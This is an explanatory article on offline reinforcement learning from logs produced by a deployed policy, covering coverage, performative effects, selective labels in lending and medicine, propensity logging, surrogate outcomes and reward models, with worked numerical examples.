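# Offline reinforcement learning from logged interactions when the policy shapes its own data

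## Learning from logs that a deployed policy produced

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, where each decision brings some reward and may change the situation for the next one. Most reinforcement learning programs learn by live trial and error. In offline (or batch) reinforcement learning, the program has to find a better way of deciding using only a stored log of past decisions and their results.

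Learning from logs is attractive when a policy's decisions affect people. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that accurate simulators of patients, users or students are hard to build, and that a program that experiments on real people can do harm, especially early on, when it has learned least. An organisation can collect a log from its ordinary operations without changing how it makes decisions.

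The log very often comes from an earlier version of the system that the organisation wants to improve. A company releases a recommender or a chatbot, records what it does, then trains and releases a successor using those records. Each release therefore shapes the data for the next. For example, customers may never give details if the chatbot doesn't ask for them, and customers it annoys may not come back.

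### States, actions, rewards and policies

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the basic setup as an agent interacting with an external environment. At each step the agent observes a *state*, a description of the present situation. It takes an *action* and receives a *reward*, a number that is higher when things go better, and the environment moves to a new state. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, use a video app as an example for policymakers. The state is the user's viewing history, the action is the next video and the reward might be the time spent watching it.

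A *policy* is a rule p that gives the probability p(a | s) of taking each possible action a in each state s. The *logging policy* (many papers call it the behaviour policy) is the one that produced the log. The *target policy* is the new one that someone wants to train or evaluate.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a run of decisions, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

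r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives at the third step adds 0.81 to the return. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, make γ less arbitrary by interpreting it as the chance that the process continues for another step. Setting γ = 0.9 then amounts to looking about ten steps ahead, or 1/(1 − γ). A policy's *value* is its expected return, and the aim is to find a policy with the highest possible value.

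A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities of the starting states, the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, the reward function r(s, a) and the discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Defining the state as the entire history so far always makes this true, as Gazi and colleagues observe, but it creates a huge number of states. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) does this for conversational agents, with the whole conversation up to the present turn as the state and the agent's complete next message as the action. An MDP that ends after a single decision is a *contextual bandit*.

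### A customer-service assistant

In a hypothetical example, an assistant can open a case by answering at once or by asking a clarifying question first. The reward is 1 if the customer's problem is solved and 0 if not. The log holds 1,000 cases.

| Opening action | Cases | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Answered at once | 900 | 450 |
| Asked a question first | 100 | 60 |

The logging policy asked first in 10% of cases. Suppose it chose those cases at random, regardless of what the customer had written. The team that runs the assistant now wants to know whether to release a target policy that would ask first 80% of the time.

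This is a contextual bandit problem if we treat it as a single choice with a single result. Modeled turn by turn, it is a longer MDP, because the assistant's question affects what happens next. The customer may reply with an order number or a complaint, or close the window, and the assistant has to act again unless the customer has left.

### Online, off-policy, offline, and offline again and again

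Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three settings by where the data come from. In *online* learning, the current policy collects fresh data, the learner uses them to update that policy, and the cycle repeats. In classic *off-policy* learning, the learner trains on data from all its earlier policies, and each new policy adds more. In *offline* learning, the dataset is fixed, and the policy interacts with the environment only after training is over.

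This setting has had several names. Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, used "batch mode" for learning from a set of four-tuples of state, action, reward and next state. "Batch" spread, but the word also fits a method that collects one batch, updates, and then collects another. Later writers therefore distinguished "pure" batch learning, which uses a fixed dataset, from "growing" batch learning, which uses one that keeps expanding. Others used "fully off-policy". Levine and colleagues chose "offline" to avoid the confusion, and the thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses it for the same reason.

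Working systems tend to learn from a growing batch. In *Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) write that real-world problems "never amount to a single policy update". Jiang and colleagues at Meta call the arrangement "batch online" and describe it as the common production pattern. The current policy runs on real users for some days or weeks, perhaps as one arm of an A/B test (a live comparison of two versions on different users). The team then retrains it offline on that batch and redeploys it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a similar routine at YouTube, which logs each recommendation and its probability, trains on the logs, and tries a new version on a small share of traffic before a wider launch. A *deployment cycle* is one round of release, logging and retraining.

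Within a single round, learning from a deployed policy's logs looks exactly like offline learning, since the dataset stays fixed during training, but the resulting policy then gathers the data for the next round. In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) label the classical approach "learn once, deploy as-is" and argue that it is incomplete wherever learning continues after release. A policy trained to avoid everything unfamiliar gives some actions almost no probability, and those actions become hard to recover even if they were good. This is a position paper, but the mechanism needs little defence, since an action with a probability of one in ten thousand is chosen only about once in ten thousand tries. Laroche and Tachet des Combes had made a similar complaint, that studying one batch in isolation is short-sighted because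 it neglects how the chosen policy affects the quality of later batches.

### Why a log is not a set of labelled examples

In supervised learning, such as training an image classifier, every example comes with the right answer. Anyone can therefore test a classifier by running it on stored images it was not trained on and counting the mistakes, even if the classifier was designed after the images were collected. Jiang and Xie think this fact is under-appreciated, and they build their account of offline learning on the contrast with it. By the standard bound they quote, 1,000 labelled images are enough to estimate a given classifier's error rate to within about 4.3 percentage points with 95% confidence.

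A log of decisions records only the result of the action taken, so it doesn't show which action was right. It doesn't show what a question would have achieved in the 900 cases where the assistant answered at once, or what an immediate answer would have achieved in the 100 where it asked. The log therefore contains half of the 2,000 possible results for these 1,000 cases. Counting successes would be enough to score a new policy that always made the same choice as the old one, but the proposed policy must choose differently in at least seven cases out of ten.

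Levine and colleagues describe the task as answering counterfactual questions about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. These questions are unavoidable because a policy that does better than the log must do something different from it. Standard supervised methods assume that the data they are used on resemble the training data, whereas offline reinforcement learning deliberately departs from that data.

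### How deployment shapes the data

A deployed policy affects its own log by influencing which outcomes get recorded, which situations come up and, sometimes, how the environment itself behaves.

A log records outcomes only for the actions the policy took, so it provides less evidence about other actions as the policy becomes more deterministic. A chatbot that nearly always gives the same reply to a given message leaves almost no data on how well other replies would work. Jiang and colleagues raise this problem for near-deterministic language models, and suggest prompting the model to choose its tone, length and use of emoji at random while it collects data. The gap is wider in systems where one of the actions yields no outcome at all. For example, a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. This is called the *selective labels* problem.

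A policy also affects which situations it encounters. An assistant that starts by asking for an order number will see many customers who have just typed one in, and some who are irritated by the question. An assistant that answers immediately will see fewer of both, even if the same customers contact it.

Errors can accumulate along such paths even when the learner is given the best action for every state in the log. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a known result about imitation, in which the learner errs with probability ε in states like the logged ones. After one mistake it may reach a state that the log does not contain and keep making mistakes from there, so the best possible guarantee on the number of mistakes over H steps grows with H²ε. If the learner can instead get correct answers for the states that its own policy reaches, the guarantee grows only with Hε. For twenty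 steps and a 1% error rate, those terms are 4 mistakes and 0.2. These are worst-case figures, and on many real problems the learner makes fewer mistakes.

The policy can also affect who uses a service. Laroche and Tachet des Combes model a service in which each user's experience determines how many users that person brings to the next round. Suppose the policy converges over time. If the average number of users each person brings then stays below one, the pool of users dies out and the log stops growing. If the average stays above one, the pool either grows geometrically or, with some probability, still dies out. A bad release therefore reduces the data the organisation collects as well as its rewards.

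A *performative effect* is a change in the environment caused by the use of a particular policy, so that the same action in the same state no longer has the same consequences. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) gives the examples of a news recommender that shifts its readers' preferences and a traffic predictor that changes the routes drivers take. Once customers learn that the assistant always opens with a question, they might put every detail in their first message, which would make the question pointless, or type "human" until a person appears.

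Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the notation M(p) for the environment when policy p is in use. M(p) is an MDP whose transition probabilities and reward function can depend on p. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which M(p) is the same for every p. Otherwise, a new policy q can have one value in M(p), where the old policy p gathered the log, and another in M(q), the environment that results from deploying q. The organisation will receive the second value. Two further questions are whether repeated retraining settles on a policy that is best in its own environment, and whether that policy is the best available.

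Mandal and colleagues' definition is narrower than the examples that motivate it. They mention that recommenders change who uses a platform as well as how people use it, but their M(p) keeps the distribution of starting states fixed. It also assumes that the environment responds in full as soon as the policy changes. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) relaxes the second assumption by letting the environment depend on its own previous dynamics as well as on the current policy, which is closer to how customers pick up habits.

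Whether a policy is steering cases or changing the environment depends partly on what the state includes. If the state includes a customer's whole history with the assistant, a customer who has learned to expect questions is just in a different state, and the environment is fixed again. Redefining the state this way is always possible in theory, for the same reason that any process can be made Markov by including its history in the state. But it helps little with a log from the old policy, because none of the customers in it have experienced the new one.

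### What standard offline theory allows for

Offline theory has a well-developed treatment of the shift in situations, based on *coverage*, the extent to which the log contains the states and actions that the target policy would produce. The simplest version that Jiang and Xie present divides how often the target policy would visit each combination of state and action by how often that combination occurs in the log, and takes the largest ratio. If this ratio is finite, and the class of functions used to predict returns is suitable, the error in the policy's estimated value shrinks as the log grows. If the target policy would visit a combination that never occurs in the log, the ratio is infinite and this guarantee no longer holds. For the assistant, treated as making a single choice, the proposed policy would ask first 80% of the time, compared with 10% in the log, so the largest ratio is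 8 and the log covers the proposed policy, though thinly.

Coverage also partly makes up for unseen outcomes. If a customer got an immediate answer, the log can't show what would have happened if they had been asked a question, but the results of comparable customers who were asked one can serve as an estimate. This works only if the log records a reward for every action. Levine and colleagues define the dataset as a complete list of states, actions, rewards and next states, but real logs have missing entries.

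The standard theory of offline reinforcement learning does not cover performative effects. It assumes, as Mandal and Radanović put it, that "a deployed policy does not affect the environment". *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same criticism of most reinforcement learning research. More data of the same kind would not solve the problem. With a million cases of every action in every state, the team would know M(p) almost exactly but would still have no evidence of how customers behave once q is running.

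Predicting anything about M(q) in advance requires an assumption that links the two environments. Mandal and colleagues assume that the environment changes only a little when the pattern of states and actions under the deployed policy changes a little, but going from asking 10% of customers to asking 80% is a large change.

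## Recording decisions and the outcomes a policy leaves unseen

The selective labels problem, in which some decisions leave no outcome to record, also arises outside lending. Judges learn whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if they grant it, employers see the job performance only of people they hire, and doctors get a diagnosis only for patients they test.

### A mistake that retraining confirms

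Suppose a lender breaks even when 75% of borrowers repay. One group of applicants has a true repayment rate of 80%, but the lender doesn't know this. It grants the group 20 loans, and 14 are repaid. Chance alone would produce 14 or fewer repayments about one time in five, but the lender concludes from the 70% rate that the group is a bad risk and stops lending to it. From then on the lender sees no new outcomes from the group, so every retrained model bases its estimate for the group on the same 20 loans and gives the same result.

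The opposite mistake, overestimating how often a group repays, tends to correct itself. If a group's true repayment rate is 70% but 16 of its first 20 loans are repaid, the lender keeps lending and soon sees the losses. The errors that last are therefore mostly refusals of people who would have repaid.

Checking the model against granted loans will not reveal these errors. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that accuracy computed only from observed outcomes can be overstated where it matters most, for instance if the defendants who were denied bail would not have reoffended. They add that this could undermine compliance with the EU AI Act, whose rules for high-risk systems call for logging and appropriate accuracy.

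The lender could instead grant 20 loans a month to applicants chosen at random from the group. After a year it would have 240 more outcomes, about 192 of them repayments. Adding the original 14 out of 20 gives 206 out of 260, or 79%. The chance that the pooled rate would still be below 75% is only about one in thirty. The choice has to be random because, if loan officers picked the 20 most promising applicants each month, the estimate would describe promising applicants rather than the whole group.

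*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) scores a repaid loan as 1 − c, a default as −c and a refusal as 0, where c is the break-even repayment rate. With c = 0.75, a repayment earns 0.25 and a default loses 0.75. Since 14 of 20 loans were repaid, the lender expects to lose 0.05 per loan, or 12 units over the 240 loans in the trial. But if it models its uncertainty with a beta distribution, as Wei does, there is about a one in three chance that the true rate is above 75%. Knowing the rate exactly would be worth about 0.019 units per later applicant, because the lender could then lend only if it was profitable. If the trial revealed the exact rate, it would be worth running for more than about 640 later applicants from the group. Because 240 outcomes give only an estimate, the lender needs to expect somewhat more.

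Wei works out the best policy for a single group with an unknown repayment rate. If later rewards count for less, the lender should keep lending until its estimate of that rate falls below a cutoff, then stop for good. The cutoff starts below the break-even rate and rises towards it as outcomes accumulate, so the lender should be more lenient early on. A lender that cares only about its average reward over an endless future should never stop lending altogether, because the loss on any one loan has a negligible effect on that average.

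Wei's model leaves out differences between applicants. Wei reports that Kilbertus and colleagues, who included them, found that a deterministic policy can make later policies worse than necessary, whereas a policy that gives every kind of applicant some chance allows the best policy to be learned. *Sequential Cohort Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) studies the same loop in university admissions, where the university updates its policy each year using only the results of admitted students.

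### Guessing the missing outcomes

Lenders have long tried to make up for these missing outcomes without granting more loans. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) defines *reject inference* as a family of techniques that correct the bias by assigning labels to rejected cases. In self-learning, for example, a model trained on granted loans labels some of the rejected applications, and the lender then retrains on both. Reward models apply the same idea beyond lending by predicting rewards for unseen cases.

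*Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reviews some older approaches. One weights each granted loan by the inverse of its probability of acceptance, so a borrower from a category with a 25% acceptance rate might count four times. Another, Heckman's two-stage model, describes the acceptance decision and the default together. Lenders can also buy information from credit bureaus about how refused applicants fared elsewhere, though some can't afford it and the data don't always exist.

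These methods are hard to test because the test data usually have the same gap as the training data. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) avoided this problem by using data from a randomised trial at a lender, which represented the whole population of applicants. Reject inference had only modest potential to improve the scoring model. Correcting the model's evaluation for the missing outcomes was more useful, and using the corrected evaluation to choose acceptance rates raised profit by about 8%. This fits the lending example, where no method can learn much about a group from 20 outcomes, but a lender that knows how uncertain its estimate is may choose a different cutoff.

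### When the population also reacts

A lending policy can change its applicants as well as hide their outcomes. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies the two problems together. It starts from repeated retraining, in which a lender releases a model, waits for the population to respond, and fits the next model to the new data. If the lender sees every outcome and the population responds mildly enough, a known theorem guarantees that the process settles on a stable model, one that is best for the population it produces. With selective labels, this guarantee no longer holds, even if the population does not react at all.

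In their counterexample, 90% of applicants have the feature x = −1, 10% have x = +1, and all of them would repay. The model has one parameter, θ, between 0 and some maximum B. It gives each applicant a score of θx, turns the score into a repayment probability with the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−θx)), and accepts anyone whose score is at least 0.

If the lender could see every outcome, training would choose θ = 0, because any increase improves the predictions for the 10% but worsens them for the 90%. Everyone would then score 0 and get a loan. But if the lender starts with θ slightly above 0, it accepts only the applicants with x = +1. They all repay, and a larger θ always fits those repayments better, so retraining on accepted cases pushes θ to B, the allowed value farthest from the right answer. If B is 5, the model's predictions are almost perfect for the loans it granted, but it gives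 the refused 90% a repayment probability of 0.7% when all of them would have repaid.

The example is contrived. The model has no constant term, so it cannot represent the fact that everyone repays. A constant term would let it do so, but the accepted cases would then leave its prediction for x = −1 undetermined.

Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy is to keep refused applicants in the training data and assume the worst about them, within limits. Suppose the lender knows only that a refused applicant's repayment probability α lies between l and u. Let ℓ₁ be the model's loss (its penalty for a bad prediction) if the applicant would repay, and ℓ₀ its loss if not. The expected loss is

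ℓ₀ + αΔ, where Δ = ℓ₁ − ℓ₀.

This is a straight line in α, so its highest value is at l or at u. The *worst-case loss* replaces the larger of the two with a smooth formula that is always above it and easier to minimise:

ℓ₀ + log(exp(lΔ) + exp(uΔ)).

Granted loans keep their ordinary training loss. In a logistic model, a refused applicant about whom the lender knows nothing (l = 0 and u = 1) pulls the prediction towards 50%. A narrower interval pulls it towards a value inside that interval.

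The intervals are based on the assumption that similar applicants have similar repayment rates. If borrowers with a credit score of 60 repaid 80% of the time, and the rate can change by at most one percentage point per point of score, then refused applicants with a score of 50 would repay between 70% and 90% of the time. If the relationship between features and repayment stays fixed, these intervals can only narrow as the lender accepts more kinds of applicants.

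The retrained model is guaranteed to eventually stay within a distance κ/(1 − η) of the stable model. κ is the largest error that the missing outcomes can cause in one round of retraining, and η, which must be below 1, is the largest share of an existing error that can carry over to the next round. With η = 0.5 the bound is twice κ, and with η = 0.9 it is ten times κ. Refusing fewer people or using narrower intervals makes κ smaller. The model may not converge, because it can keep moving within that distance. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that the stable model may be far from the best one available.

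The experiments simulated 400 rounds of lending with 100,000 applicants in each, based on American credit-score data. Each model's decisions raised or lowered applicants' scores, and training included a penalty for unequal average scores between Black and white applicants. The robust method ended at a distance of 0.212 from the stable model, closer than any other method that lacked the hidden outcomes. Training on accepted cases from the last three rounds gave almost the same results as training on the last round alone, so adding data that still lacked rejected applicants' outcomes did not help. A doubly robust estimator, which requires every applicant to have some chance of a loan, diverged. But a method that fills in missing labels with its own predictions matched the loss of the full-information model when the population reacted more strongly, despite ending farther from the stable model.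 Comparing distances may therefore overstate the robust method's practical advantage.

Those results also assume that the lender knows how fast repayment rates can change between similar applicants. It can't learn this from accepted cases under a fixed cutoff, because two theories may make the same predictions for accepted applicants but different ones for everyone else. When Valdrighi and colleagues estimated this limit on the rate of change from 2,000 randomly accepted applicants, they got 0.287 instead of the true 0.15. The distance to the stable model rose to 0.363, though the loss rose by only 0.001. Even a method designed to work without refused applicants' outcomes needs either expert judgement or a batch of random acceptances.

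### What to write down at the time

Some gaps in a log are avoidable. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes a system called the Decision Service, which records the context, the chosen action and the probabilities at the moment of choice. A fuller record for the customer-service assistant might look like this:

| Field | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The customer's message and account type | A new policy can be applied to the same situation |
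| Available actions | Answer or ask; transfer unavailable after 6 p.m. | An impossible action differs from a rejected one |
| Chosen action and propensity | Asked first, 0.10 | Analysts can reweight the case for another policy |
| Action carried out | Answered at once, after a business rule intervened | The choice and its execution may differ |
| Policy version | Model, prompt and settings | The propensity belongs to one particular policy |
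| Reward and its time | Solved, three days later | A pending case is not a failure |
| Status | Completed, crashed, abandoned or filtered out | Failed cases still count |

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* warns that logging often goes wrong. Systems record incorrect probabilities, or engineers accidentally feed the probabilities to the model as features. In a complex product, business logic may also override the policy's choice, and the log may then record the final action as though the policy had chosen it. For example, if the policy chooses to ask a question but a rule makes the system answer immediately, the log pairs the probability of asking with the result of answering.

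Dropping failed cases can change a conclusion. In the assistant's log, asking first succeeded in 60 of 100 cases and answering at once in 450 of 900. If the assistant had also asked first in 20 cases that crashed and never reached the log, the real success rate of asking first would be 60 out of 120, or 50%, which is no better than answering at once. Discarded cases can also distort what the next policy learns, as the coding company Cursor found with discarded tool calls.

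Timing matters most when outcomes take a long time to appear. A lender that grants 20 loans a month at random will have made 240 loans after a year, but it will know all their outcomes only if the loans are short. If it counts every loan without a default as repaid, the newest loans will look the safest because they have had the least time to default.

### Deterministic policies and missing propensities

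The most important field is usually the propensity. *StreamingBandit; Experimenting with Bandit Policies* (2016) describes software that stores it with each decision whenever possible, so that analysts can use the log to evaluate other policies. The propensity is sometimes hard to record, for example when the action is a number from a continuous range, such as a price.

A deterministic policy has a propensity of 1 for the action it takes and 0 for every other. Importance-weighted estimation divides by the propensity, so it can't recover the value of an action the policy never takes. Knowing the policy's exact rule doesn't help, because the log still contains no results for that action.

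*Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl et al., 2010) shows that changes in policy over time can partly solve this problem. Suppose that a website always shows advert A on Monday and advert B on Tuesday, with the same number of visitors each day. The combined log is then as useful as if a coin toss had determined each visitor's advert, provided that the visitors on the two days are alike and the policies were not chosen using the data that will be used for evaluation. Regular retraining can easily violate the second condition.

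When the propensities are missing, Strehl and colleagues estimate them from the log by predicting how often each action occurs in each context. If an action's true propensity is 0.02 but the estimate is 0.01, each of its rewards gets a weight of 100 instead of 50, which doubles the action's apparent value. To limit such errors, they set a floor under the estimates. A floor of 0.05 limits the weight to 20, but the action's estimated value then averages 40% of its true value. Rare actions therefore look worse than they are, and a good one may be overlooked. Recording the true propensities when the actions are chosen avoids both errors.

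### Decisions based on information outside the log

Estimating propensities works only if the log contains everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Logs of human decisions often omit some of these factors. For example, a loan officer may notice that an applicant is evasive about a previous debt and never write it down.

Suppose that half the applicants with identical records make a good impression in person and repay 90% of the time, while the other half make a bad impression and repay 50% of the time. The true repayment rate for that record is 70%. If the officer accepts 80% of the first half and 20% of the second, 82% of the accepted applicants in the log will have repaid. A lender with a break-even rate of 75% might automate the process, accept everyone with that record and lose money. Reweighting can't fix this, because all the accepted applicants have the same recorded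 features and so the same estimated acceptance propensity of 50%.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) uses the fact that some officers or judges are more lenient than others. If cases are assigned at random, someone refused by a strict officer resembles people whom a lenient officer accepted. For each officer, the true repayment rate is at least the share of *all* applicants who were accepted and repaid, and at most that share plus the share refused.

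The officer above accepted 50% of applicants, and 41% of all applicants were accepted and repaid, so the true repayment rate lies between 41% and 91%. Suppose a more lenient colleague accepts everyone who makes a good impression and 80% of the rest. The colleague accepts 90% of applicants, and 65% of all applicants are accepted and repay, which narrows the range to between 65% and 75%. The lender can now tell that accepting everyone would at best break even.

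An exact answer needs stronger assumptions, such as that all the officers use their private impressions in the same way, which Chen and colleagues consider often implausible. They tested the methods on 10,459 real loan applications with known outcomes, simulating ten decision-makers and hiding the outcomes of the refused cases. Reweighting by recorded features did about as well as ignoring the problem. The method based on ranges did better than both, and its advantage grew as the hidden information had more influence. It even beat the exact method when that method's assumption was true, perhaps because its quantities are easier to estimate.

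When a policy chooses at random and records the probabilities, only chance makes its decisions differ between people with the same record. Nothing outside the log can then influence both the decision and the outcome.

### How to choose the probabilities

In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) ask which logging probabilities minimise the error in the estimated value of a target policy when rewards are 0 or 1.

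If the designer knows nothing about the rewards or the future target policy, and every action must have some chance of being chosen, the safest choice is to give all actions the same probability. With unequal probabilities, estimates would be least accurate for a target policy that always chose the action logged least often. Equal probabilities minimize this worst-case error and also produce a log that can serve many purposes. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) used uniformly random choices of news article to build a benchmark for comparing algorithms.

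A designer who knows more can do better. The part of the error that depends on the logging policy is the sum, over actions, of

(target probability)² × success rate ÷ logging probability.

An action therefore deserves more records if the target will use it often, and also if it often succeeds, because a successful record enters the estimate with its full weight while a failed one enters as zero. Douglas and colleagues call the tension between these aims the *reward-coverage tradeoff*. The sum is smallest when each logging probability is proportional to

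target probability × √(success rate).

In one example, one action succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%. If the target policy chooses the better action 90% of the time, the best logging policy chooses it about 96% of the time. If the target policy chooses the better action 10% of the time, the best logging policy chooses it 25% of the time.

The customer-service assistant succeeds 60% of the time when it asks first and 50% when it answers at once. The proposed policy would ask first in 80% of cases. The formula gives 81% as the ideal logging probability for asking first, but the actual log used 10%. By Douglas and colleagues' measure of error, the log's 1,000 cases evaluate the proposed policy about as accurately as 134 cases split evenly between the two openings, or 69 cases logged at the ideal probability.

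The gap can be larger when there are many actions. Douglas and colleagues simulated a recommender with 10,000 items and a target policy that chose equally among the ten best. One logging policy chose uniformly among all 10,000 items, and the other chose equally among the ten with the highest estimated rewards. With 1,000 records, the second policy gave an estimate as accurate as the first did with 100,000. The uniform policy needed more records because it chose one of the target policy's ten items only about once in every 1,000 choices.

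This comparison somewhat favours the second policy, because it began with noisy but informative reward estimates, which a new system may not have. A policy that logs only ten items also collects no data on target items outside that set, and the resulting bias does not shrink as the log grows. When the estimates are noisy, Douglas and colleagues recommend moving them towards the average before using them. For example, if noise accounts for half the variation in the estimates, an estimated success rate of 12% in a context where the average is 4% should be adjusted to 8%.

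The formula also has a drawback for the lender, because it gives zero probability to actions the target policy would never take. This is efficient for evaluating that target, but if the new lending policy also refuses the group that repays 80% of its loans, the lender will again collect no outcomes from that group. To find out whether the target is missing good borrowers, the lender has to try some actions that the target would not take.

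### The cost of randomising

Random choices have drawbacks, some of which affect the people subject to them. Users of a recommender usually see a few dull suggestions, although Douglas and colleagues note that choosing uniformly from a large catalogue could noticeably degrade the service. They describe earlier work on "safe" logging, which requires the average reward to stay above a fixed proportion of the reward under an existing policy.

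The stakes are higher in lending. If the group's true repayment rate is 80%, about 48 of the 240 random borrowers will default, and if it is 70%, about 72 will. Wei points out that a default can damage the borrower's creditworthiness as well as costing the lender money. But at an 80% repayment rate, about 192 people will also get and repay loans that the lender would otherwise have refused. Continuing to refuse the group therefore harms people too, though the log never records that harm.

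Randomising is easiest to justify when the evidence leaves real doubt about which decision is better and a bad outcome is recoverable. The lending trial could meet both conditions if the loans were small. Random bail decisions or random refusals of a needed diagnostic test would be much harder to defend, and *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), an earlier paper by Valdrighi and colleagues, acknowledges that deploying a policy to learn from it may be infeasible in such settings. If cases there are randomly assigned to judges or doctors, existing differences in how they decide can supply some of the missing evidence without further randomisation, though often only as a range of possible values.

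## Filling in missing rewards with a learned model

Better logging leaves fewer rewards missing, but many training methods need a reward for every action they consider, including actions with no recorded result. The usual solution is to predict the missing rewards with a model fitted to the logged outcomes. How to build that model depends on why the reward is missing. The policy may not have taken the action, the outcome may not have been observed, it may arrive too late, or people may have compared responses without scoring them.

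### Actions the policy did not take

For the customer-service assistant, the team would train a model on the 1,000 logged cases to predict success from the customer's message and the opening action. For each new message, the model would score each possible opening action, perhaps 0.62 for asking a question and 0.48 for answering immediately. The team would then use these scores to train the policy to favor the higher-scoring action, so real outcomes would affect the policy only through the model.

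The success rate for asking first, which has 100 cases, is less reliable than the one for answering at once, which has 900. Even ignoring differences between messages, their standard errors are 4.9 and 1.7 percentage points, respectively.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

Medical datasets often count untested patients as healthy. Chang and Wiens (2024) point out in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* that doctors undertest women for cardiovascular disease, so a model trained on such data may recommend tests for women less often than for men.

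Their method replaces the assumed negatives with predicted labels, called *pseudo-labels*, as self-learning does for refused loans. One model learns the probability of illness from tested patients only, and another learns the probability t that a patient gets a test. Tested patients keep their real results, and each untested patient gets the predicted probability of illness, q, as a label. The illness model then trains on all patients, and the labelling and training repeat until the predictions settle.

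For untested patients, the training loss has an extra term, −q log(1 − ty), where y is the model's new prediction. This term lowers predictions most for the kinds of patients doctors usually test, because those groups have more recorded diagnoses than equally ill groups that doctors test less. If q is 0.40, the loss is lowest at a prediction of about 0.35 when t is 0.5, and about 0.30 when t is 0.9. When t is 0, the extra term vanishes and the prediction stays at 0.40, so the model learns nothing new about patients doctors never test. In simulations and a sepsis task based on real clinical records, the method reduced performance gaps between groups without making the model worse at telling ill patients from healthy ones.

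Predicting a missing label accurately does not help if the label measures the wrong thing. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of predicting the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for medical need. A treatment programme can raise costs while improving health, so a reward for low costs would count a successful treatment as a failure.

### Outcomes that arrive too late

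Suppose the team cares most about whether customers renew their subscriptions six months later. It can't wait that long before every release, so it could use a *surrogate index*, a prediction of the long-term outcome from short-term measurements. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes how an analyst fits the index to historical data that contain both the measurements and the outcome, then applies it to each person in a new experiment and compares the groups.

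Suppose that, in the past, 80% of customers renewed when their problem was solved and 60% renewed when it wasn't. Each solved case then gets a reward of 0.80 and each unsolved case gets 0.60. The proposed policy should raise the share of solved cases from 51% to 58%, so the index predicts that the renewal rate will rise by 1.4 percentage points.

This prediction relies on two assumptions. *Surrogacy* means that the policy affects renewals only through the short-term measurements. This fails if, for example, a question makes customers two percentage points less likely to renew even when it helps solve their problem. Asking an additional 70% of customers would then lower the renewal rate by 1.4 points and cancel the whole gain. *Comparability* means that the old relationship between solved problems and renewals still holds in the new experiment.

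*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. In 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the short-term value of the long-term metric. But two months is not very long, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

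A policy can learn to exploit these exceptions. Facebook removed some quality terms, including one against clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active than other users. A policy rewarded for the first month's activity would have learned to show clickbait.

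Surrogates learned from ordinary usage data are also confounded, because people with more free time both use a service more this week and stay with it longer. In a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, the music service, observational methods often gave biased estimates of long-term effects, sometimes with the wrong sign. Estimates based on a surrogate can also look too precise. In the renewal example, the index takes only the values 0.60 and 0.80, while real renewals are 0 or 1. A standard confidence interval based on the index would be less than a quarter as wide as one based on real renewals, but it would leave out any error in the index itself.

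Predicting the long-term outcome is harder still when the policy keeps acting. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (2024) notes that nearly all surrogate research assumes a single intervention, followed by some measurements and then the outcome. The assistant would keep asking questions for the whole six months, so the first week's measurements could not capture its full effect.

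### Comparisons instead of scores

People often find it easier to say which of two chatbot replies is better than to score either one. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe the standard way to turn such choices into rewards. A reward model gives each reply y a score R(y), and the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).

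In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model scores replies, and a reply that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The policy then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and further training makes the policy more likely to write high-scoring replies.

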